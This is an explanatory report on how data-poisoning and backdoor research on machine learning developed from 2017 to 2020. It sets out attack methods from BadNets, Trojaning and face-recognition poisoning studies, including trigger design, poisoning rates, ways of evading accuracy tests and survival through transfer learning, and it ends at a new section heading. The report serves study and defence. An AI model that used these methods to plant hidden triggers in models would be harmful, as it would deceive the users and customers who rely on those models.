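# Poisoning and backdoor attacks on machine learning, 2017–2020: how the early research developed and what it established

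## What poisoning and backdoors are, and what was known before 2017

Data poisoning is an attack on machine learning in which someone changes or adds training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Such an attack can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when an input contains the attacker's trigger. The trigger may be a pattern, an object, a word or some other property of the input. Some researchers call a backdoor a Trojan. An attacker can also plant a backdoor without touching the data, by tampering with the training process or the finished model. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers demonstrated all of this on neural networks, the kind of model behind modern image recognition and language processing. The idea of corrupting what a program learns from is older and comes from computer security, where the programs were spam filters and worm detectors.

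### Training, testing and what a test can miss

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. To build one for road signs, an engineer collects photographs and labels each with the correct sign. The classifier contains adjustable numbers called weights, which usually start out random. Training computes a single number, the loss, that measures how wrong the outputs are on the labelled photographs, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient descent repeats this step many times. It takes no account of why a pattern predicts a label. If the photographer took every stop-sign picture in the rain, wet pavement would become evidence for a stop sign.

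A model could also reach a low loss by memorising its training examples, so the engineer keeps some labelled examples out of training and counts how many of them the finished model classifies correctly. This held-out test set gives a fair estimate of performance on new inputs, provided they resemble the test set.

A backdoor makes a model give an output chosen by the attacker when the input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger. For example, an attacker might add photographs of stop signs with a small sticker to the training data and label them "speed limit". The model can lower its training loss on these pictures by linking the sticker to that label, and still classify ordinary stop signs correctly. If no photograph in the test set shows the sticker, the backdoored model can score as well as one trained on clean data. A tester who does not know about the sticker has no reason to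 include it, and there are too many possible patterns to try them all. Researchers therefore report two figures: clean accuracy, the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model classifies correctly, and attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output, or target label.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. The oldest goal is to lower overall accuracy until the model is useless, which a held-out test reveals because the score drops. In triggerless targeted poisoning, the attacker instead wants the model to misclassify one chosen input, such as a single photograph, without altering that input. A held-out test is unlikely to reveal this, because the photograph probably isn't in the test set, and one extra error in 10,000 images would change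 the accuracy by only a hundredth of a percentage point. The third goal is a backdoor, which targets any input to which the attacker can add the trigger.

Newcomers often confuse poisoning and backdoor attacks with adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model trained without interference gets it wrong. The attacker looks for mistakes the model already makes, without changing the training data or the weights. In poisoning, the attacker creates the mistake during training. Backdoors resemble adversarial examples when the model is used, since in both cases the attacker submits an altered input, but the backdoor attacker chose the alteration in advance and trained the model to respond to it.

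### Spam filters and worm detectors

Theoretical work came first, with Michael Kearns and Ming Li proving a limit in 1993 on learning from partly corrupted data. According to the summary in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), a learner that must keep its error rate below ε can generally do so only if the adversary controls less than ε/(1+ε) of the training points. For an error limit of 10%, that is about 9% of the data.

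Practical attacks appeared in 2006, many of them against programs that generated worm signatures. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine, and a signature is a set of byte strings that a firewall can use to recognise it. One such program, Polygraph, compared a pool of suspicious network traffic with a pool of innocent traffic and extracted the strings that distinguished the worm. Its designers had reported that it still worked when 80% of the suspicious pool was noise. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, found that deliberate noise could defeat it when it made up only 50% of the pool. In their attack, each copy of the worm travelled with a decoy that contained some of the same random strings but not the bytes that exploit the vulnerability. Polygraph tended to group each copy with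 its decoy, and so built signatures from the random strings they shared.

That attack depended on Polygraph mistaking decoys for worms. The same year, Polygraph's designers, Newsome, Karp and Song, showed in *Paragraph* that poisoning could work even when the samples were labeled correctly. They put useless strings into real worm samples. Polygraph made those strings part of the signature, so it missed later copies that lacked them. The researchers estimated that a worm Polygraph could otherwise have stopped after it had infected 0.5% of vulnerable machines could reach 33% with this attack.

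Attackers could also do the opposite and make a signature generator block legitimate traffic. Kim and Karp had presented another generator in *Autograph*, which watched for machines that scanned the network and learned blocking rules from their traffic. Chung and Mok (2006) attacked this kind of system in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*. Against Autograph, an attacking machine first scanned the network so that it would look infected, then sent packets that imitated legitimate traffic to some service. Autograph responded with rules that blocked the service's real users.

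Barreno and colleagues (2006) introduced terms for classifying such attacks. A causative attack influences the training data, while an exploratory attack probes the learner for weaknesses without altering training, as adversarial examples do. An integrity attack gets something harmful past the system, and an availability attack causes so many errors that people stop using it. Either kind can be targeted at a few inputs or indiscriminate. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) later added attacks on privacy in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. In these terms, the allergy attack is a causative availability attack, and a backdoor is a causative integrity attack. Barreno and colleagues also suggested catching causative attacks by testing a retrained intrusion detector on a set of known intrusions and their variants. This works only to the extent that the defender can guess what the attacker wants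 to get through.

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, showed how much the breadth of an attack's damage matters for detection. It studied SpamBayes, a popular filter that scores each word by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. In a dictionary attack, the filter was trained on emails containing tens of thousands of words, all labeled as spam. This raised the spam scores of ordinary words, so the filter began to block legitimate mail. About 100 such emails in a training set of 10,000 made the filter useless. That 1% share somewhat understates the size of the attack, because the emails were so long that, at 2% of the messages, they held more than six times as many words as all the original mail combined. A second, focused attack used only words likely to occur in one expected email, such as a competitor's bid for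 a contract. When the attacker had good information about that email, the attack kept it out of the inbox 90% of the time.

Nelson and colleagues also tried a defence that discards any training message that makes the filter perform noticeably worse on a validation set. In a small trial, it caught every dictionary-attack email and flagged no ordinary ones. It failed against the focused attack because that attack affected a future email that was not in the validation set.

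### Poisoning as a two-level optimisation

Earlier attackers had worked out by hand which data would mislead a particular system. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) computed it instead. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible gap between them. The attack started with a copy of a training image with its label flipped, calculated which small change to the pixels would most increase the classifier's error, made that change, retrained the classifier and repeated the process. They tested the attack on classifiers trained on 100 images to tell two handwritten digits apart. In the runs shown in the paper, a single poisoned image raised the error from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%. The attack visibly changed the images. For example, a 7 labelled "1" gradually straightened until it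 looked like a 1.

Later papers wrote this kind of attack as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\max_{D_p \in \Phi} \; L(D_{val}, w^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_{w} \; \mathcal{L}(D_{tr} \cup D_p, \, w)$$

The right-hand part is the victim's ordinary training, where $D_{tr}$ is the clean training data, $D_p$ the poisons, $w$ the weights, $\mathcal{L}$ the training loss, and $w^*$ the weights that training produces. The left-hand part is the attacker's problem, where $\Phi$ is the set of poisons the attacker can use and $L$ is the trained model's loss on $D_{val}$, clean examples the attacker has set aside to measure the damage. The attacker can change $w^*$ only by changing $D_p$.

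For example, suppose a toy detector learns a single number, $w$, the typical size of a request to a server, and flags any request whose size differs from $w$ by more than 2. Its training loss is the sum of squared distances between $w$ and the training values, so the trained value $w^*$ is their average. The clean values are 4, 5, 5 and 6, so $w^*$ is 5 and the detector accepts sizes from 3 to 7. The attacker may add one value $x$ between 0 and 10, which changes the average to $(20 + x)/5$, or $4 + x/5$. If the attacker's validation values are 4 and 5, the attacker tries to maximise the loss $(4 - w^*)^2 + (5 - w^*)^2$, which is 1 for the clean detector. The best choice is $x = 10$, which moves $w^*$ to 6 and raises the loss to 5. The detector now accepts sizes from 4 to 8, so it flags a harmless request of size 3.5 and accepts one of size 7.5 that it would have flagged before.

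Barreno and colleagues analysed a more robust version of this detector, which retrains only on points it already accepts, so an attacker has to move it gradually. They proved that an attacker needs at least $N(e^D - 1)$ poisoned points to move the detector's centre by $D$ times its radius when it starts with $N$ clean points. With 100 clean points, a shift of one radius takes at least 172 poisoned points, and a shift of two takes at least 639.

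The formula also covers the other goals of poisoning, each with a different objective. For a backdoor, the attacker looks for poisons that give the model a low loss both on ordinary inputs with their true labels and on triggered inputs with the target label.

The problem is hard because the attacker needs to know how $w^*$ responds to a change in the poison. In the toy example, $w^*$ moves by one fifth of a unit for each unit of $x$. For a support vector machine, the conditions that hold at the end of training yield an exact formula. For a model with $p$ weights, the same approach involves inverting a $p \times p$ table of second derivatives, which takes time proportional to $p^3$. Even an early convolutional network for digits, with about 450,000 weights, would need a table of about 200 billion entries. Some shortcuts avoid writing the table out, but they still assume that training has reached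 its minimum quite precisely, and engineers usually stop training a deep network well before that. The attacker must also retrain the model after every small adjustment to the poison.

Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, replaced the full inner problem with a short training run. Their method trains the model for a fixed number of steps, between 60 and 200 in the experiments where they report the number, and measures the loss on the validation data. It then works backwards through the training, undoing each gradient-descent step to recover the earlier weights, so it doesn't need to store them. As it does this, it adds up how much the poison influenced each step, and the total gives the direction in which to change the poison. The amount of computation grows with the number of training steps, but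 the method never has to build the giant table.

This worked well against small models. On a spam dataset, an attacker who controlled 15% of the training data could push the error of two linear classifiers up to 30%, and that of a neural network with ten hidden neurons up to 25%. On handwritten digits, poisons that made up less than 6% of the data almost doubled the error of a linear classifier. The method could also target a particular kind of error. When poisons made up less than 4% of the data, the error rate on the digit 8 rose from roughly 20% to 50%, mostly because the classifier now classified 8s as 3s.

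Muñoz-González and colleagues added ten poisons to 1,000 training images of three digits. The error of a convolutional network barely changed, while that of a linear classifier rose from 2% to 4.3% under the same conditions. Poisons made for the linear classifier had no effect on the network. Their paper was arguably the first to compute poisons through every layer of a deep network. (Koh and Liang, earlier in 2017, had frozen the network's features and poisoned only a classifier on top of them.) But the attack was a proof of concept, and Muñoz-González and colleagues suggested that deep networks may be more resilient. Five years later, Cinà and colleagues still considered it unclear whether attacks on overall accuracy could seriously damage deep networks in practical settings.

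In early 2017, most of the evidence on poisoning concerned small models, and most of the attacks did damage that an accuracy test would reveal. Exceptions included Arturo Geigel's 2013 paper on neural-network Trojans and Kloft and Laskov's *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), which studied poisoning meant to get attacks past an anomaly detector. Huang and colleagues describe a similar scheme, in which an attacker adds slightly more junk traffic to a network each week until the detector no longer flags a flood. Cinà and colleagues date targeted poisoning to 2017, which overlooks the focused attack on SpamBayes in 2008. Attacks that lower accuracy have a weakness when the attacker is hired to train the model, because the customer can check its accuracy before accepting it and, as Cinà and colleagues point out, would reject a visibly worse one.

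## The five papers of 2017 that put backdoors into neural networks

Five papers from 2017 showed that a neural network can contain behaviour chosen by an attacker and still score well on an ordinary accuracy test. Two are dated without a month, so their exact order is uncertain.

- August 2017: Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained networks that misclassified any image with a small mark on it, such as a stop sign with a sticker. A longer version followed in 2019.
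- 2017, month unknown: Liu, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, added backdoors to finished networks without the original training data. This was a technical report from Purdue University, and the group presented the work at a security conference in February 2018.
- 2017, month unknown: Ji, Zhang and Wang, in *Backdoor Attacks against Learning Systems*, made small changes to a network's weights so that it misclassified one chosen image.
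- October 2017: Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017), in *Neural Trojans*, hid an extra function in a network of the kind that a company might buy ready-made.
- December 2017: Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, planted backdoors in face recognition by adding a few dozen images to the training data.

In the first four papers the attacker trains or alters the network, while in the fifth the attacker only adds images to data that somebody else uses for training.

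### Stamping a trigger on training images

Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who designs a network, pays someone else to train it, and checks the accuracy of the result on a private test set. A dishonest trainer could most simply build a backdoor by attaching a second network that detects the trigger and then overrules the first, but the customer would notice the extra parts. The researchers therefore asked whether the customer's own network could learn both jobs with only its weights changed.

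The first experiments in BadNets used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The network was an ordinary convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors called filters across the image, and it classified 99.5% of the test digits correctly. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which is dark in ordinary MNIST images.

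To plant the backdoor, they picked some training images at random, stamped the trigger on copies, and gave the copies the labels they wanted. They then added the copies to the original data and trained the network again. Each original image stayed in the training data with its true label, so the two images differed only in the bright pixels. In some runs they also had to adjust settings such as the size of the training steps.

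In one version of the attack, the trigger made the network label one particular digit as another, and the researchers tried all 90 combinations. With the single-pixel trigger, the network failed to give the target label on at most 0.09% of triggered images, and its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. A second version was more demanding because the network had to recognize the digit as well as detect the trigger. It raised the label of every triggered digit by one, so that a 3 was labeled as a 4. The network's error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network without the backdoor, and it failed to give the attacker's label on 0.56% of triggered images.

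The attack still worked when stamped copies made up 10% of the training data, the smallest share for which Gu and colleagues reported results. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so 10% means at least 6,000 stamped copies. Larger shares made the trigger slightly more reliable but slightly reduced accuracy on clean images. Adding thousands of images is easy for a trainer who controls the whole process, but probably impossible for someone who has to get them into another person's dataset unnoticed.

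The second experiment used a detector that finds traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The researchers digitally pasted one of three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note, onto the signs: a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. They trained a separate network for each trigger. The networks classified stop signs as speed-limit signs 90.3% of the time with the yellow square, 94.2% with the bomb and 93.7% with the flower.

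The detector without a backdoor had an average accuracy of 90.0% on clean images. The backdoored ones scored 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, which would probably satisfy a customer. But accuracy fell more on clean images of speed-limit signs, the class that the attacker had chosen as the target. In the detector backdoored with the bomb trigger, it dropped from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious, but would have found it hard to know what accuracy to expect without a backdoor-free network for comparison.

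Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. Their backdoored network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This showed that a trigger learned from digitally edited pictures could work on a physical object. They tested only one sign, however, so the result doesn't show how often the trigger would work at different distances and angles or in different weather.

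### Backdoor neurons and the Swedish signs

A network consists of layers of neurons, units that each add up their weighted inputs and pass on a number called an activation. Gu and colleagues looked for the neurons that detected the trigger. In the digit networks, some filters in the first layer appeared to detect only the trigger. The sign networks had no such filters in their first layer, perhaps because stickers appear on signs at many sizes and angles, so the network would have to combine several layers to detect them. But in the sign networks' last convolutional layer, three groups of neurons had high average activations on images with the trigger and almost none on clean images. These are known as backdoor neurons.

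The backdoor neurons' location in the convolutional layers matters for transfer learning, in which a user adapts a network trained on one task to a new one. Users often keep the convolutional layers, which extract general features such as edges and shapes, and retrain only the layers after them. Gu and colleagues simulated a user who downloads the backdoored American traffic-sign network and adapts it to Swedish signs. They retrained the last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish photographs and left the convolutional layers, including the backdoor neurons, unchanged.

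The Swedish signs fell into five new classes, so the original target label no longer existed. Gu and colleagues instead counted the attack as a success if the trigger lowered accuracy. The adapted network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. When a network without a backdoor was adapted in the same way, the trigger lowered its accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%. The backdoor had survived in a weaker form, which lowered accuracy by about 13 points but could no longer force a chosen answer.

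The abstract of *BadNets*, by Gu, Liu and colleagues, gives a drop of 25%, and the longer 2019 version repeats that figure from the same measurements. The larger number comes from an extra step in which the attacker, before releasing the American network, multiplies the weights leading into the backdoor neurons by a factor *k* so that they react more strongly to the trigger. The table shows the effect on the Swedish network, with the difference between the two accuracies in the last column.

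| Strength *k* | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on triggered signs | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no strengthening) | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 |
| 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 21.6 |
| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% | 23.2 |
| 30 | 65.3% | 40.5% | 24.8 |
| 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% | 28.1 |
| 70 | 60.8% | 32.8% | 28.0 |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% | 28.6 |

Within one network, accuracy drops by about 25 points at a strength of 30. Gu and colleagues connect the figure with a strength of 20, where the drop is 23.2 points. They may have compared the 45.1% on triggered signs with the honest network's 70.2% on the same signs, which gives 25.1 points. Either way, the headline figure depends on strengthening, which also lowers clean accuracy. At a strength of 30, clean accuracy was 7.4 points below that of the honest Swedish network.

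The backdoor neurons probably also responded to some features of ordinary signs, and so were less cleanly separated from the rest of the network than the average activations suggested. If they had been completely inactive on clean signs, multiplying their inputs would not have affected clean accuracy. Instead, clean accuracy fell steadily, to 59.4% at a strength of 100.

Such an attack also needs users who download networks without checking them. The 2019 version therefore examined the Caffe Model Zoo, an online collection of trained networks. Of 27 networks with their own description pages, 20 had no checksum, which is a short code computed from a file so that users can detect tampering. Keras, a popular programming library, listed checksums, but a bug kept it from enforcing them. When the researchers replaced one with zeros, Keras still accepted the download.

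### Adding a backdoor to a finished network

Unlike a dishonest trainer, an attacker who downloads a published network usually doesn't have its training data, and retraining the network only on images stamped with the trigger can damage what it has already learned. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, by Liu, Ma and colleagues, solved this by using the network to generate both the trigger and a substitute for the missing data. Their main example was a public face-recognition network.

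First, the attacker chooses the trigger's shape and position, such as a small square in one corner, but not its colours. The attacker also selects, from one of the middle layers, the neuron whose connections from the previous layer have the largest total weight. Gradient descent then adjusts the pixels inside the shape to make that neuron's activation as high as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. In one case, this raised the activation from 0 to 107.

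In the second step, the attacker makes a substitute for the training data. For each person the network can recognise, the attacker starts with an average of many public face photographs and adjusts the pixels until the network identifies the picture as that person with high confidence. The attacker also smooths the picture so that the network won't learn from noise during retraining. The result usually looks nothing like the person, but it only has to preserve an answer the network already gives.

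In the last step, the attacker retrains only the layers after the selected neuron, using two copies of every substitute picture, one unaltered with its own label and one stamped with the trigger and labelled as the target person. This strengthens the path from that neuron to the target label and weakens other paths to that label, so that the model doesn't start to identify ordinary faces as the target person.

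Liu and colleagues tried several alternatives that show why the method needs all these parts. When they built the trigger around a randomly selected neuron, it worked on 47.4% of stamped images from the original dataset, compared with 91.6% for a well-connected neuron. When they built it to activate the target person's output directly, it worked on only 18.7%, compared with 100% for a trigger built around an inner neuron. In an earlier attempt, they retrained the network on stamped public photographs without any substitute data. The trigger then worked on 99% of stamped faces from that public set but only 36% of those from the original dataset, which showed people for whom the network already produced a strong output.

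They tested the full method on five applications. The table gives the results for the four that are classifiers. "Original data" came with each network, while "outside data" came from other collections.

| Application | Trigger | Clean accuracy lost, in points | Success on original data | Success on outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Coloured stamp | 2.6 | 95.5% | 100% |
| Speech recognition | Short background noise | 3.0 | 100% | 100% |
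| Age estimation | Coloured stamp | 0.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Sentence attitude (positive or negative) | Five added words | 3.5 | 90.8% | 88.6% |

Liu and colleagues reported an average loss of clean accuracy of 2.35 points and an average success rate of about 97%. These averages exclude the fifth application, a car in a driving simulator, because its network outputs a steering angle instead of a class. The researchers trained this network to steer slightly right when a certain billboard came into view. Its steering error stayed at 0.018 on the normal road but rose to 0.393 near the billboard, and the car eventually left the track.

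The face-recognition results depended heavily on the trigger's appearance. A trigger spread across the whole image like a watermark worked on 59.1% of original images. One that covered 4% of the image worked on 71.5% and lowered clean accuracy by 22.8 points, while one that covered 10% always worked and did not lower clean accuracy. In a test of transparency, success fell from 98.8% for a solid trigger to 36.2% for one that was 70% transparent. The 36.2% figure is hard to reconcile with the overview of results, where Liu and colleagues list 70% transparency next to the 95.5% success rate.

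Their claim about speed has a similar problem. They wrote that the attack could change a very complex network within a day, but on their laptop the attack on the face network took about three and a half days, nearly all of it spent making the substitute data. The attack on the speech network took only about seven hours. Even three and a half days is short compared with the weeks or months that, according to Liu and colleagues, it usually takes to train such a network.

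An attacker could also make the altered network look better than the original. Liu and colleagues retrained the network on data that included the public dataset users would test it on, and the age network then scored 7.9 points higher on that dataset than before. They noted that the gain came from overfitting to the test data. The backdoor became less reliable, and in the face network its success rate on original data was 67.2%.

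As with the Swedish signs, part of the effect survived transfer learning. The researchers adapted the backdoored age network to recognise gender by retraining its last two layers. It classified 76.2% of normal images and 56.0% of triggered ones correctly, while a network without the backdoor, adapted in the same way, scored 76.7% and 74.8%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the trigger removed most of the backdoored network's advantage over chance.

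### When the input is its own trigger

Ji and colleagues also altered a finished network, but they used "trigger" to mean one specific input, such as a photograph of one patient's skin. The attacker makes the network misclassify that input without adding anything to the picture. By this report's definitions, this is closer to triggerless targeted poisoning than to a backdoor, except that the attacker changes the weights rather than the training data.

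Ji and colleagues studied networks that developers use as building blocks. One such block, the feature extractor, turns an image into a list of numbers, and a classifier turns those numbers into a decision. Many developers download the extractor and train only the classifier. Ji and colleagues searched active software projects on GitHub and found about 27,000 that involved machine learning, of which 1,300 used one of four popular extractors.

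The attacker has to find weights that matter for the chosen image $x^*$ and hardly matter for other images. Ji and colleagues measured this for each weight $w$ with

$$\Delta_w = \frac{\partial \sigma_{y^*}}{\partial w} - \sum_{y \neq y^*} \frac{\partial \sigma_y}{\partial w}$$

where $y^*$ is the class the attacker wants and $\sigma_y$ is the score that the system gives to class $y$. The first term is the rate at which the wanted class's score rises as the weight increases, and the second is the same rate for all the other classes together. A large positive value means that increasing the weight would push the image towards the wanted class, and a large negative value means that decreasing it would.

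The attacker calculates this number for the chosen image, and a similar one for a set of ordinary reference images. In each layer, the method selects weights that are in the top 30% for influence on the chosen image and in the bottom 30% for influence on the reference images. It shifts each weight by a small fixed amount in the direction that helps the attack, and repeats the process until the system misclassifies the chosen image or no suitable weights remain. The attacker doesn't know which classifier the victim will attach, so they train a simple stand-in to calculate the scores.

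Ji and colleagues tested the attack on a copy of a well-known skin-cancer screening system, which they trained on public images of three kinds of lesion. In each of 200 trials, they tried to make the system classify one randomly selected malignant image as benign. The attack reached a 95% success rate by changing 4.27% of the weights, none by more than 0.001. Accuracy on other images changed by less than 2.5%.

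The 95% success rate was for a developer who trained only the classifier. When the developer also retrained the extractor, the rate fell to about 50% for changes of the same size. Changes ten times larger raised it to 100% but did more damage to accuracy on other patients. The attack still succeeded in most cases when the attacker had access to only 20% of the training images.

In one respect the screening system was an easy target, because it recognised only 59.8% of malignant lesions even without an attack. Many of the lesions it did recognise may have been close to the border between two classes, where a small change is enough to alter the result. Lesions that the system already missed would have counted as successful attacks if the trials had included them, but the trials probably left them out, because the success rate with the smallest changes was only about 10%.

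Liu and colleagues at the University of Maryland used a whole category of inputs as the trigger. In their scenario, a company buys a trained network from a supplier, for example to control who may enter a building. The supplier could train the network to recognise a spy's face as an employee's.

In their experiment, the network's official task was to read handwritten digits, and the trigger was the digit 4 printed in a computer font. They trained ten small networks, each on 60,000 handwritten digits and 864 printed 4s (about 1.4% of the data), and used a different target label for the printed 4s in each network. On average, the networks gave the target label to 99.2% of new printed 4s in fonts outside the training set. Their clean accuracy was 97.77%, compared with 97.97% for a network without the hidden function.

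The experiment tested the networks on only 152 printed digits, and for one of the ten networks the target label was 4, the correct answer. The attacker's job was also easy, because printed 4s look much like one another and rather different from handwritten ones. Still, the other nine networks showed that a buyer who tests a network on handwritten digits can miss what it does with printed ones.

### Backdoors from a few dozen photographs

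Chen and colleagues dropped the assumption that the attacker handles the network. Their attacker might be an employee who helps collect photographs for a face-recognition system and adds a few with the wrong name. The researchers used a public collection of about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, taken from YouTube videos. DeepID, a face-recognition network, had an accuracy of 97.83% when trained on the clean images. When measuring the attacks, the researchers accepted an answer only if the network gave it a probability above 0.85.

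The least demanding attack works for one photograph. The attacker makes five copies of a picture of a face, adds slight random noise that changes each pixel value by at most 5 on a scale from 0 to 255, and labels them all with another person's name. After training on them, the network gave that name to the original picture and to 20 new noisy copies. This worked in all ten repetitions, and accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%. The network had learned little more than that single picture, so this attack doesn't help an attacker who wants other faces to pass as the target.

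For that, the attacker needs a trigger that can go on any face. One option is to blend a second picture into the photograph:

$$x' = \alpha k + (1 - \alpha)x$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $k$ is the trigger picture and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the trigger shows. If a pixel has the value 100 in the photograph and 200 in the trigger, an $\alpha$ of 0.02 changes it to 102, and an $\alpha$ of 0.2 changes it to 120. The attacker can use a faint trigger in the training data, where a person might look at the images, and a stronger one later to fool the trained network.

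Chen and colleagues tried this with a cartoon of Hello Kitty and with a picture of random noise. They added 115 training images in which Hello Kitty was almost invisible, at an $\alpha$ of 0.02. The trained network then gave the target label to 83.0% of faces shown with the cartoon at 0.2, and to 37.3% at 0.1. The noise was harder for people to notice, so the researchers could use it at 0.2 in training. With 115 such images, the attack succeeded 97.4% of the time with the trigger at 0.5, but only 1.8% of the time at 0.1.

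A person cannot blend a cartoon into their face in front of a camera, so the researchers next used a pair of glasses as the trigger. They pasted the same glasses onto pictures of different faces and labelled them all as the target person. With medium-sized glasses, 57 images gave a success rate of about 90%. They also combined blending with the glasses, making the glasses faint in the training images (an $\alpha$ of 0.2) and fully visible when attacking the trained model. With medium or large purple sunglasses, 57 images gave a success rate of more than 90%.

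Other glasses worked much less well as triggers. With 57 faint images of large black-framed reading glasses, the attack succeeded 7.25% of the time. With 115 images of the medium size, it succeeded 22.13% of the time. Once the attacker added 577 images, it succeeded more than 90% of the time with every pattern. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses were easier to learn because they cover more of the face. Their summary figure of "around 50" images is therefore correct only for a well-chosen trigger, since a poorly chosen one needs about ten times as many.

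Of 600,000 images, five are about 0.0008%, 50 are about 0.008%, 57 are about 0.0095%, and 577 are about 0.1%. The smallest share that Gu and colleagues reported for digits was 10%, about a thousand times the share for 57 images, although they had no reason to look for the minimum. The dictionary attack on the SpamBayes filter had needed about 1% of the training emails.

The attack is less surprising than the poisoned share of the whole dataset suggests, because all the poisoned images carry one person's name. The collection has an average of about 470 images per person, so with 57 added, roughly one in nine pictures with the target's name shows the trigger. For a person with only 100 genuine images, the poisoned share would be more than a third. Chen and colleagues also balanced the training by drawing 90 images of each person in every round, 115,470 in total. For an average target, about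 ten of those 90 would be poisoned, so over 450 rounds the training would use triggered images thousands of times.

The researchers also tested real glasses. They photographed five friends from five angles, first in a pair of sunglasses and then in a pair of reading glasses. To test one person, they trained the network on the photographs of the other four, together with digitally edited images, so that the network had never seen that person's face. With the sunglasses, 40 poisoned images were enough for the network to identify two of the friends as the target in all five photographs. For the other three, some photographs still failed after 200 poisoned images. The reading glasses were less reliable, but after 80 poisoned images at least one of each person's five photographs worked, which may be enough at a door that lets people try again.

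Finally, Chen and colleagues attacked a network that had learned to recognise faces from clean data. They trained only its last layer on the poisoned images and kept the other layers fixed. Five noisy copies of one photograph still worked every time. With the clean layers fixed, the faint purple sunglasses needed about ten times as many poisoned images as before, and 577 gave a success rate of 85.4%. The random-noise trigger needed only about a tenth as many as before, and 11 were enough for 99.9%. A defender would not know in advance which kind of trigger to expect.

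## What the attacker was assumed to control

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In 2017, Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who controlled the whole training process, while Chen and colleagues assumed one who could only add a few photographs to the training data. The table compares six attackers from the research of 2017 to 2020, including two that the 2017 backdoor papers did not cover. One is a participant in federated learning, where many people train on their own data and a server combines their updates into one shared model. The other is a programmer whose training code other people download and run.

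| Attacker | Access to data, labels, weights and training process | Knowledge of the victim | Must the input change at test time? | What the defender can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired trainer | All four | Network design and training data, but not the customer's private test set | Yes, to add the trigger | The finished model and the customer's own clean data |
| Publisher of a pretrained model | All four until publication, none afterwards | Little about the user's new task | Yes | The model, and the user's data for the new task |
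| Someone who alters a published model | The weights, often without the original data | The whole published model, but not how users will adapt it | Yes for a backdoor, no for one chosen input | The model, and the original file or its checksum if available |
| Contributor of data | Some training examples, sometimes with their labels | Possibly none | Yes for a backdoor, no for triggerless targeted poisoning | Data, training process and model |
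| Participant in federated learning | Their own data and labels, and the updates they send | The shared model, which the server sends out | Yes for an added trigger, no if some ordinary inputs already have the chosen property | The shared model, and the updates unless encryption hides them |
| Author of training code | None directly, but the code handles all four as it runs | Perhaps only the type of task | Usually | The code, the data and the model |

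How hard the attack is depends on what the attacker controls. An attacker hired to train a model can test the backdoor and fix any problems with it before delivering the network, while one who only contributes training data may never find out how the victim trained the model.

Assumptions about what the attacker controls also affect which defences can work. Searching the training data for poisoned examples helps against a malicious contributor, because the defender holds the poisoned data. The customer of a dishonest trainer holds only the clean data they sent, so a search would find nothing and they would have to examine the network itself. Defences against contributors therefore often fail against trainers, even though a trainer can carry out the same attacks by adding the same poisoned examples.

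### Two conditions for a successful backdoor

Gu and colleagues wrote their attacker's goals as two conditions on the weights $\Theta'$ that the trainer returns:

$$A(F_{\Theta'}, D_{valid}) \geq a^*$$

$$\text{for every } x \text{ with } P(x) = 1: \quad \arg\max F_{\Theta'}(x) = l(x) \neq \arg\max F_{\Theta^*}(x)$$

In the first condition, $F$ is the network the customer designed, $A$ is its accuracy on the customer's private validation data, and $a^*$ is the lowest accuracy the customer will accept. In the second, $P(x)$ is 1 if the input $x$ contains the trigger, $l(x)$ is the attacker's label for that input, and $\Theta^*$ denotes the weights an honest trainer would have produced. "Arg max" gives the class with the highest score.

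The attacker therefore has to reach the customer's accuracy threshold but doesn't have to match an honest network. The customer might take the threshold from experience, from a simpler model trained in-house or from the contract. A customer who required an average accuracy of 85% from the traffic-sign detectors would have accepted all three backdoored networks. Requiring 90% would have ruled out two of them, but the honestly trained network scored 90.0% and would only just have passed.

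The customer can't check the second condition, because they know neither the trigger nor the honest weights. The condition also covers every triggered input, and the experiments did not meet that standard, since between 6% and 10% of the stickered stop signs did not get the attacker's label. For a published network that users adapt to a new task, Gu and colleagues relaxed the condition and counted any answer that differs from the honest network's as a success.

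### The argument for a weaker attacker

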